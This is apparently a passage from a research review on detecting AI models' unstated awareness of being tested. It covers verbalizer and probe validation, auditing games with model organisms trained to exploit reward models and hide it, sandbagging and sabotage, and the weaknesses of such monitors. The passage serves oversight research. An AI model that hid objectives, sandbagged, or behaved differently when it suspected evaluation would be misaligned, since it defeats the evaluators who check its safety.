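Convergence can also mislead when the measures share a cause other than the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined attempts to infer models' underlying capabilities from the correlations among their benchmark scores. The main "capability" that standard methods extracted appeared to be a proxy for model size. The scores were correlated because bigger models do better at nearly everything.

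### Whether the property has to cause the reading

Because of correlations like these, some psychologists want a stricter definition of validity. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The two definitions can give different results for a verbalizer. Suppose a contrived prompt makes a model suspicious and also, through a separate part of the activations, leads the verbalizer to write about tests. The descriptions would correlate with the suspicion and confirm many of the network's predictions, but they would not be a valid measure of it on Borsboom's definition. They would be wrong when a contrived prompt failed to make the model suspicious, or when a realistic one did.

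Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, weighs both accounts for language models, and a third from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that this does little to help researchers say what the score measures. The objection to the causal account is that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have an ability like reasoning, beyond behaving as if it did. Interpretability research might one day answer that, but so far it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge.

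Freiesleben therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network. Borsboom had argued that few psychological terms, if any, get a definite meaning from their place in a network. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are thin because it is harder to test the same people on many constructs than to run one more benchmark on a model.

This position is reasonable for reasoning, but it applies less well to evaluation awareness. A suspicion at a particular point in a conversation is closer to the narrow things that researchers have located, and they can strengthen or weaken a candidate for it by steering. Evaluators also want to know whether the suspicion caused the model to act differently. A network of correlations is still useful to them, especially when they have only output access, because a tool that fails the network's predictions is probably not worth using. However, a tool that passes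 may still not meet Borsboom's condition.

### Measuring unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues carried out the most detailed validation of this kind on their verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A second model graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as aware if the grader judged that at least one of the 50 showed awareness of an evaluation. The grader counted "This is a safety evaluation context" but not a mention of an Indian chemistry exam format. Another grader looked for awareness that Opus 4.6 had stated in its own text.

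Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. That sounds high, but the rule that one description is enough magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions from ordinary conversations, and its errors were independent, it would flag

$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 78\%$$

of ordinary transcripts. The actual figure was far lower. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the coding tool Claude Code, the method flagged 2, or 4%, which corresponds to roughly one false alarm per 1,200 descriptions. The control with real conversations therefore says more about false alarms than the hand-graded sample does.

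The researchers then made three changes that ought to raise or lower the model's suspicion and checked whether the measurement followed.

They first compared known groups, using seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations and real conversations. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated awareness. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. The 5% threshold is only a rough guide to noise. Two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above the threshold may not differ from ordinary use.

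The researchers next steered the model. They took the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested, subtracted those for a matched control prompt, and then added the difference to the model's activations at every layer or subtracted it from them. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they steered toward testing and fell when they steered away, even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two question-and-answer benchmarks on which the model stated no awareness.

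They also had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. One multiple-choice GPQA question gave laboratory measurements and asked for the compound. In the new version, a chemist writes "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized" and asks which of four candidates fits. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise.

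#### Direction without calibration

These results support comparisons, such as the claim that Opus 4.6 recognized one set of prompts as tests more often than another, but not absolute rates. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a reading of 20% is not an estimate of how often the model thinks someone is testing it. The rule of one description in 50 is arbitrary, and a rule of two in 50 or one in 100 would give different figures for the same model.

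On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness of being tested than the model stated outright. Sampling explains part of the gap. If a model expresses suspicion in a stretch of 40 tokens within a 4,000-token response, the chance that 50 random tokens all miss that stretch is about $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. But the researchers found that even descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it, so sampling is not the whole explanation. A model that has just written that it may be in a test is the nearest thing to a known positive case, and the verbalizer missed it. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a model believed a test scenario was real.

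### The figures for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a similar method in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but took one reading per turn instead of 50 per transcript. The verbalizer described the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model began to reply. The transcripts came from automated audits, in which another model plays out scenarios designed to provoke bad behavior. A judge had removed transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring.

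| Awareness of evaluation | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Unstated only | 6.5% |
| Stated only | 0.8% |
| Both in the activation and stated | 0.3% |

The method flagged seven of about 2,700 turns of real Claude Code use, or 0.3%. The rate was much higher in the audits, but besides being tests, the audits are full of shutdowns, crimes and emergencies. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

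The table also gives a rough hit rate of about a quarter. The model stated its awareness in 1.1% of all turns, and the verbalizer detected it in 0.3% of all turns. Some of the misses may be correct readings, since the model could have become suspicious only while writing its reply. Unstated awareness appeared in under 7% of turns but in 28.7% of conversations, because a conversation has many turns. For the same reason, these percentages are not directly comparable with those for Opus 4.6.

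Anthropic had a second instrument, a probe direction built from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without a statement that it was a test. If both instruments measured evaluation awareness well, their readings should have converged as Pouillet's did, but they were only weakly correlated. Anthropic describes the probe as somewhat noisy, but the disagreement alone does not show which instrument is inaccurate.

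The system card treats cases that both instruments flagged as stronger evidence. In one, the model was playing a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium. It reasoned as if the danger were real, while the verbalizer described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". But even unrelated instruments would sometimes flag the same turns. The verbalizer flagged 6.8% of turns, and the card counted the top 5% of probe readings as flags, so both would flag about 0.34% of turns by chance. The examples would be stronger evidence if the card reported how far the actual overlap exceeded that rate.

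Steering an early version of Mythos Preview provided some causal evidence that something related to being tested influences its behavior. When the researchers suppressed directions for testing, monitoring and behaving differently under observation, the model stated awareness less often and behaved somewhat worse, mainly by cooperating more with misuse. Random directions, taken from pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller or no significant effects. However, the experiment does not show that the verbalizer reads the same thing that influences behavior. Scenarios with high unstated awareness also showed no obvious difference in alignment scores.

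### Belief or test-like text

Nearly all of these results have a rival explanation. The verbalizer, like a probe, may be responding to text that looks like a test, whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

Evaluations contain more test-like text than ordinary conversations do, so both explanations predict the difference between the groups. Making a prompt more realistic removes the test-like features along with any reason for suspicion. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but the researchers built the steering vectors from a prompt about testing and added them at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may just have described what they added.

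One result favors the rival explanation. In both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts, the model was helping a colleague design evaluations, which is no reason to think it was being evaluated itself. Another result counts against that explanation. The researchers included real traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful requests or attempts to get around safeguards, which can look a lot like an alignment evaluation. Measured awareness was low there too, so the verbalizer does not react to every prompt with an alarming subject.

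Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their verbalizer could infer things that an activation does not contain. They suspect it has less opportunity to do this than a model answering a follow-up question about the transcript, because it sees only one activation at a time. But a single activation can contain the gist of a prompt, and if the prompt is a blackmail story, the gist may be enough for the verbalizer to infer the rest.

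Evaluators can't solve the problem by statistically removing the influence of the text. Cronbach and Meehl show how this works when the unwanted influence is irrelevant to the construct. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with such knowledge, at least $0.40^2$, or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. But test-like text is also what makes a model suspicious, so removing its influence would remove most of the real signal too.

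#### An experiment that would separate them

The solution is to change what the model believes while keeping the text identical. Nobody seems to have done this for a verbalizer, but the methods exist. A researcher could train two copies of one model on documents about a meaningless detail, such as whether the system prompt gives the server's location as Oslo or Lima. The Oslo-test copy learns that Oslo servers run evaluations and Lima servers handle real users. The Lima-test copy learns the reverse.

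Both copies then read the same finished transcripts, half with each location, and the verbalizer describes their activations at the same tokens. Let $F$ be the share of transcripts it flags. The quantity of interest is

$$D = [F_{\text{Oslo-test}}(\text{Oslo}) - F_{\text{Oslo-test}}(\text{Lima})] - [F_{\text{Lima-test}}(\text{Oslo}) - F_{\text{Lima-test}}(\text{Lima})].$$

If the verbalizer responds only to the text, $D$ is 0, because both copies read the same words and the two brackets are therefore equal. If it responds to the model's belief, the first bracket is positive and the second is negative. For example, if it flags 30% of transcripts when a copy should expect a test and 10% otherwise, the brackets are 20 and −20, so $D$ is 20 − (−20), or 40 percentage points.

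The result would mean little without three precautions:

- The researcher needs separate evidence that the training changed the copies' beliefs. She could first teach the model a habit like the one Hua and colleagues used, writing type hints in evaluations. If each copy then writes more type hints at the location it associates with tests, a value of $D$ near 0 counts against the verbalizer.
- The verbalizer must come from the original model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a verbalizer which starts as a copy of a specially trained model inherits knowledge of what that model learned, so it might recognize the meaning of "Oslo" without help from the activations. They also report that verbalizers seem to work well on fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully.
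- Some transcripts should mention the location without applying it to the current conversation, for instance in an old server log that a user wants proofread. A verbalizer that flags these as often as the others is detecting the topic of testing, the mistake it apparently made with the two Claude Code transcripts.

Outside researchers could run the experiment on the open models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released verbalizers for. For a closed model such as Opus 4.6, they would need the developer to train the copies and either run the verbalizer or share the activations.

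## Measuring evaluators' accuracy on models with known hidden states

Researchers can train a model to have a particular objective, belief or secret, and then ask evaluators who don't know what it is to find it. The researchers can check the answers because they know what they planted, whereas they can't look up an ordinary model's internal states. The trained model is a planted-state model, usually called a model organism, and the exercise is an auditing game. If the evaluators also examine ordinary models, the researchers can count how often the evaluators find a planted state and how often they report one that isn't there.

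A game measures the reliability of an evaluator's whole process, including her choice of tools and her interpretation of the readings. This matters because a good reading doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a planted behavior of cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder applied to the model's activations picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditing AI agent had this clue, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the cheating.

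### A model that exploits its graders' mistakes

In the best-known game, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that the researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 mistaken preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

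The model's objective in such an auditing game is partly inferred, because a model trained to exploit 47 preferences of reward models might learn only those 47 behaviors and no general objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same objective and tested whether it generalized to five preferences left out of the behavioral training. The model began to exploit those too, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models. Because the test relies on behavior, it is better evidence of an objective than of any particular internal state.

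Two techniques that need only the model's outputs gave very different results on the original and the replica. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it continue a third-person account of the assistant's odd behavior. Marks and colleagues reported that, on the original, the first revealed something about the reward-model preferences in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. At 11.4%, an evaluator who drew 50 independent samples would almost certainly see a clue. On the replica, both rates were close to zero.

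The replica's activations were more informative. One sparse autoencoder feature became active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or gave the populations of countries, all preferences from the invented paper. The researchers don't know whether a team would have understood what the feature meant, because nobody played the game with the replica.

### Automated auditors

Human teams can play a given auditing game only once, and few people have the skills for it. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave Marks and colleagues' model to AI agents, which can restart as often as needed. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often because it settled too early on a wrong hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success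 rate rose to 42%.

Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were essential to these successes. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the sparse autoencoder helped only when its own training data included the documents about the Oxford paper. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as an indirect way to find incriminating documents. Nobody auditing a model with an unknown problem would know which documents to include.

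Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with their verbalizer, the natural language autoencoder. They trained both it and a sparse autoencoder, used for comparison, only on general text. The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original game. To win, the agent had to establish that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

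Agents with the natural language autoencoder could do this without any of the planted model's training data, while the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any version of the game. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of its activations, and found the habit described as a known reward-model bias. The descriptions mainly helped agents connect the model's odd habits to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

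This is good evidence that the method can uncover a planted objective, but weaker evidence that it reads a state from a particular activation. The verbalizer started as a copy of the planted model, so it had already learned about the Oxford paper and could have supplied the explanation from its own knowledge after recognizing the habit. The difference may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, because the knowledge came from the model either way, but it is crucial for an evaluator who wants to know whether the model suspected a test in one conversation.

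The result also depended on the choice of layer. The researchers chose one just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Output from autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to guide this choice.

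### Output access compared with deeper access

AuditBench contains 56 models, each deliberately given one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if at least one guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

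The three best tools needed only the planted model's outputs. In all three, a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts. Depending on the tool, the planted model then continued plain text, wrote the user's next message, or completed an answer whose opening words the helper had chosen. Success rates were 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. The agent never used plain-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

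Tools that read or changed activations did worse than these three, and steering the model toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered model confessed to faults it didn't have. But access to activations helped with some models. In one group of models, the agent discovered a model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It discovered the hostility in 15 runs with plain-text completion.

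Despite these results, outside evaluators may still lack some of the access they need. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) report in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that outside auditors generally have only output access before a model's release, and they class having the model continue a half-written user message as a non-standard form of that access. An evaluator might have to ask the developer for the features that worked best in AuditBench.

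Access to a model's outputs may also seem effective because a model with a planted hidden state reveals it when asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanations, and some learned to cite facts the rule didn't use.

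An automated evaluator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some trials it also saw the model's explanations or the output of one interpretability tool. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | Models with correct explanations | Models with no training in explanation | Models with misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
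| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching works backward through the network to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. It was about equally useful for all three kinds of model. The model's own explanations were the best evidence when they were correct and worse than no evidence when they were misleading. An evaluator who sees only outputs usually doesn't know which kind of model she is evaluating, so she can't tell whether the explanations are helping.

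Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools helped so little. For 80 of the car-buying models, they measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. The share was 55.5% for relevance patching but only 2.3% for the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate activation as if it were the model's last. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact it was scoring, whether or not the model used it, so the information it picked up from the activations was mostly the subject matter of the input.

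### Games that include harmless models

Every model in AuditBench and in Marks and colleagues' game has something to find, so these tests can measure how often an evaluator succeeds, but not how often she would accuse a harmless model. Two other games included harmless models, with opposite results.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators tried to detect which of five models were sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Two were sandbagging. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The evaluators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes for deception. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models, so they classified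 only one of the five correctly.

The evaluators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, and this exposed the one they had missed. But some harmless models also improved with training, and the evaluators still classified only two of the five correctly.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence by averaging scores over thousands of transcripts.

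The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, which probably explains much of the difference between the two games. Both are also too small to establish error rates. An auditor who catches three saboteurs out of three might have a true hit rate as low as 37%, and one who clears two harmless models out of two might have a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. (These are one-sided 95% limits.)

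### What a positive finding is worth

An evaluator needs both rates to know how much to trust a positive finding, and she also needs the base rate, which is the share of models that have the state. Suppose that her method finds a hidden objective in 80% of the models that have one, raises a false alarm for 10% of those that don't, and 5% of all models have one. Among 1,000 models, 50 have a hidden objective and she finds 40 of them. She also flags 95 of the other 950. The chance that a flagged model really has a hidden objective is

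$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} = \frac{40}{135} \approx 30\%.$$

The same method can look far better in a game, because researchers include so many models that have the hidden state. If three models in five have a hidden objective, as in Treutlein and colleagues' game, 92% of the method's positive findings are correct. An evaluator should therefore combine the hit and false-alarm rates from a game with a base rate for real models. Nobody has a good estimate of that base rate for hidden objectives. It may be far higher for evaluation awareness, and if it were 50%, 89% of the same method's positive findings would be correct.

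She could also use a second method and report a hidden objective only when both methods find one. How much this helps depends on whether the methods make mistakes about the same models. The table assumes both methods have the rates given above.

| Methods that flag the model | Flagged, with hidden objective | Flagged, without | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 40 | 95 | 30% |
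| Two, with independent errors | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 32 | 47.5 | 40% |
| Two, with identical errors | 40 | 95 | 30% |

If the two methods' errors are independent, a second positive has the same likelihood ratio as the first, 0.80/0.10 = 8. If the second method repeats half of the first's false alarms, the second positive's ratio falls to 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. Requiring both methods to agree also means the evaluator finds fewer of the hidden objectives, only 64% rather than 80% if errors are independent.

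The sandbagging game shows that methods that seem very different can share errors. The harmless models' distracting habits made their transcripts look suspicious and also set off the probes for deception. The same could happen with a probe and a verbalizer that both react to test-like text. Evaluators can measure the overlap by running both methods on many harmless models, including some with unusual habits, and counting how often both flag the same model.

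### Whether planted states are unusually easy to find

All of this assumes that an evaluator would do about as well on an ordinary model as on one with a planted hidden state. There is strong evidence that she might do worse. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the activations of models before and after training on one narrow subject. The differences revealed the subject even when the models were processing unrelated text. The paper concluded that such traces are artificially strong compared with those left by realistic training, which mixes many subjects and goals.

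Karvonen and colleagues suggest why interpretability tools did well in earlier games but did not help them predict naturally occurring behavior. A planted secret often appears in the activations as an unexpected concept. If a model has a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for concepts that are active at the start of its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. But an ordinary mistake usually comes from something in the prompt, so the auditor has to work out which of many expected concepts caused it.

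An unstated suspicion of being tested seems to fall between the two. If nobody has mentioned a test, the concept of testing may stand out the way a planted secret does. But the suspicion is also a response to the prompt, so a tool could produce the same concept from the prompt's content even if the model suspected nothing.

Researchers usually respond by planting states in several ways and testing whether a method works on all of them. AuditBench used two ways of planting a behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. Average success across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest combination to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

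Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, more systematically varied how habits were planted in models. They trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Even so, the training method greatly affected how easily four interpretability tools could detect a habit. The most realistic method, which worked the habit into the data from the developer's original training, often produced the models in which habits were hardest to detect. Detection was usually much harder still in models that had picked up a habit by imitating another model's answers.

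A hit rate therefore measures the planting method as well as the evaluator. *AuditBench* recommends testing on many kinds of planted model because nobody knows which kind most resembles future models. This gives an evaluator a range of hit rates, but the rate for naturally arising states may fall outside it. Poor planting can also distort results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities and make its writing unnatural, and proposes checking for such damage before using the model in a game.

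Planted states can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that they directly trained their sandbagging models to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that learned to underperform by itself might write down its plan. Either kind of state could therefore be harder to find, although most of the evidence from interpretability tools suggests that natural states are.

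#### A natural case that training data confirmed

The most direct reply is to test a method on a state that nobody planted and look for independent evidence afterward. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, which they then found. In one conversation, the user's mention of vodka was a possible cause of the Russian reply. But the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

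The researchers examined five conversations where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions fit the faulty training examples. These paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, so a model trained on them would learn to guess a user's native language from slight clues.

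These examples are valuable confirmation because the training data is independent of the verbalizer. If the verbalizer had invented the references to Russian, we would have no reason to expect faulty training examples of just this kind. However, the examples directly confirm only the source of the habit. They are indirect evidence that the model represented this particular user as a Russian speaker.

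The case was also easier than most. The behavior was obvious, whereas a model's suspicion that it is being tested may leave no obvious trace in the output. The cause was also often easy to guess without activations. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, Opus 4.1 named the cause first in 9 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.5 did so in 3 of 10.

One confirmed case also doesn't show how often an audit's explanations are correct, because researchers are more likely to publish a hypothesis that turned out to be right. To measure that rate, a developer could list all of an audit's proposed explanations before anyone searches the training data, then publish how many the data supported.

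## Inferring one model's internal states from another model

An evaluator without access to a closed model's internals can often inspect those of a similar open model. Anyone can download the weights of Llama, Qwen, OLMo and many other open models, whose developers trained them with broadly the same methods and kinds of text as closed models. If the open models internally represent safety tests as tests, a closed model may well do so too.

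### The argument from shared training

The inference has three premises:

1. The readable model and the target had similar training.
2. Similar training tends to produce similar representations.
3. The readable model represents safety tests as tests.

The evaluator concludes that the target probably represents them as tests too. Shared training is a common cause of the state she reads in the other model and the state she infers in the target, so the target does not have to influence her.

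Reading other models can also supply the figures that this kind of inference needs. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know whether the usual training methods produce the state in 90% of models or in 20%, and considers both equally likely. If she reads $k$ models trained this way and finds the state in all of them, her probability that the target has it should be

$$\frac{0.9^{k+1} + 0.2^{k+1}}{0.9^k + 0.2^k}.$$

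This is 0.55 before she reads any model, 0.77 after one and 0.89 after three, and it never exceeds 0.9. The calculation assumes that the target is a typical member of the group and that the models she reads are independent examples of the group, so three sizes of the same model provide less evidence than three models from different developers.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give an unusually explicit version of the second premise. They propose that if two models share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training data, then some layer of one matches some layer of the other up to an affine map, which is a matrix $A$ plus a constant shift $b$:

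$$h^{\text{target}}(x) \approx A\,h^{\text{readable}}(x) + b$$

They reason that both models learn the same regularities in the text, such as which words occur together. An evaluator usually can't confirm that a closed model meets the condition about data.

An evaluator can form a belief about the target using only evidence from other models, but applying a probe to the target requires the target's activations, because a probe is a formula for activation vectors. An evaluator with only output access therefore can't use a transferred probe unless the developer runs it for her. Experiments with transferred probes are still useful to her, because a probe that works on two models is evidence that they organize some information in the same way.

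### Why coordinates differ when representations match

A probe built for one model usually fails when applied unchanged to another, even when both models represent the same things. The entries of an activation vector have no fixed meaning. Rotating the vectors can leave a network's outputs unchanged, as with the matrix $Q$ that cancels between two layers, so two training runs can represent the same information in different coordinates.

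Suppose model B is model A with every vector rotated by 90 degrees, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. The probe, trained on model A, classifies a text as a test if the vector's first entry is positive. The anchors are two example texts that both models have processed.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 2 | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
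| Probe score for the new prompt | 3 | −4 |
| Cosine between new prompt and anchor 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cosine between new prompt and anchor 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The probe classifies the prompt as a test in model A and as an ordinary conversation in model B, although the models differ only in their coordinates. The cosines are the same in both models because rotating two vectors together does not change the angle between them. The cosine of that angle is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For anchor 1, it is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0)/5 = 0.6 in model A and (−4 × 0 + 3 × 1)/5 = 0.6 in model B.

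A verbalizer that starts as a copy of one model faces the same obstacle with another model's activations.

### Probes that read angles to anchors

A relative representation describes an activation by its angles to a fixed set of anchors instead of by its own entries. Moschella and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In October 2026, Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used it to move probes between language models:

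1. Run both models on the same anchors, for example 300 trivia questions.
2. For each new text, join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector and compute its angle to each anchor's vector. This gives 300 numbers, whatever the size of the model.
3. Train a linear probe on these numbers in the readable model.
4. Apply the probe, unchanged, to the same 300 numbers from the target.

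Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so ordinary probes can be moved between them and compared with anchored probes. On trivia tasks, the moved ordinary probes had an average AUROC of 0.480, no better than guessing, while anchored probes had 0.940. Ordinary probes trained and tested on the same model averaged 0.966 across six models.

The 0.940 figure combines two tasks. Anchored probes averaged about 0.99 at predicting which answer the target was about to choose, and about 0.89 at predicting which answer was correct. Neither task requires much information specific to the target. The correct answer depends only on the question, and capable models mostly choose it, so a probe can succeed because both models understood the question. An evaluator, however, wants to know whether the target has a suspicion that another model might not have after reading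 the same prompt.

Other tasks depend more on the individual model. In one, each model wrote its own solutions to math problems, and the probe predicted from the first 128 tokens whether the solution would be correct. In another, the probe predicted whether a separate safety model would label the target's reply unsafe. The table shows AUROC for anchored probes. For the transferred probes, Bakker and Louizos chose the source model by how well its probe worked on other readable models, without using labels from the target.

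| Task | Trained on the target | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Correct trivia answers | 0.937 | 0.896 |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct math solutions | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Correct math solutions, GPT-OSS-20B as target | about 0.79 | about 0.52 |

The math result is the best evidence here that models organize information about their own performance similarly, but it could also arise because problems that are hard for one model are often hard for another. Transfer also weakens detection more in practice than AUROC suggests. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of safe replies, probes trained on the target model caught 82.0% of unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts, while transferred probes caught 63.5%.

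Transfer can fail completely even when the target model's activations contain the information. GPT-OSS-20B's activations predicted correct solutions well, but not in the way the other models' did. Llama-3.2-3B gave a similar result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A probe trained on its own activations worked well, but every transferred probe performed near chance. So a target model may have test awareness even if a transferred probe doesn't detect it.

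The results on size are more encouraging for someone who can read the internals of only small models. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model itself. A probe trained on the larger model performed at chance on the smaller one. Bakker and Louizos found that probes generally transferred better to models that answered more questions correctly.

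### Maps from one model to another

A researcher can also fit a map that converts one model's activations into another's. Model stitching tests such a map by running text through the early layers of the first model, converting the activations, and passing them to the later layers of the second. If the combined model performs well with a simple map, the second model's later layers can use what the first model's early layers computed.

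In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. The table gives the average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better. Assigning equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
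|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched models work, but most of them predict text worse than either model alone, so the maps lose something, and what they lose varies between representations. Chen and colleagues took vectors that made Gemma 2 2B answer in a particular language, mapped them to the 9B model, and used them to steer it. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others, although the two models belong to the same family. An evaluator therefore can't infer that a "this is a test" direction transfers just because most directions do.

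Models can develop similar representations even without shared training text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine small models, each trained on a single language. It used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two models match in which sentences they represent as similar. The average score was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 after the researchers shuffled the sentences so that they no longer matched.

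They then fitted one rotation for each pair of models on about 4,000 translated sentences. After the rotation, a sentence's nearest vector in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible maps did worse. The rotation's better result matters because a rotation preserves every angle, so it has much less freedom to force a match.

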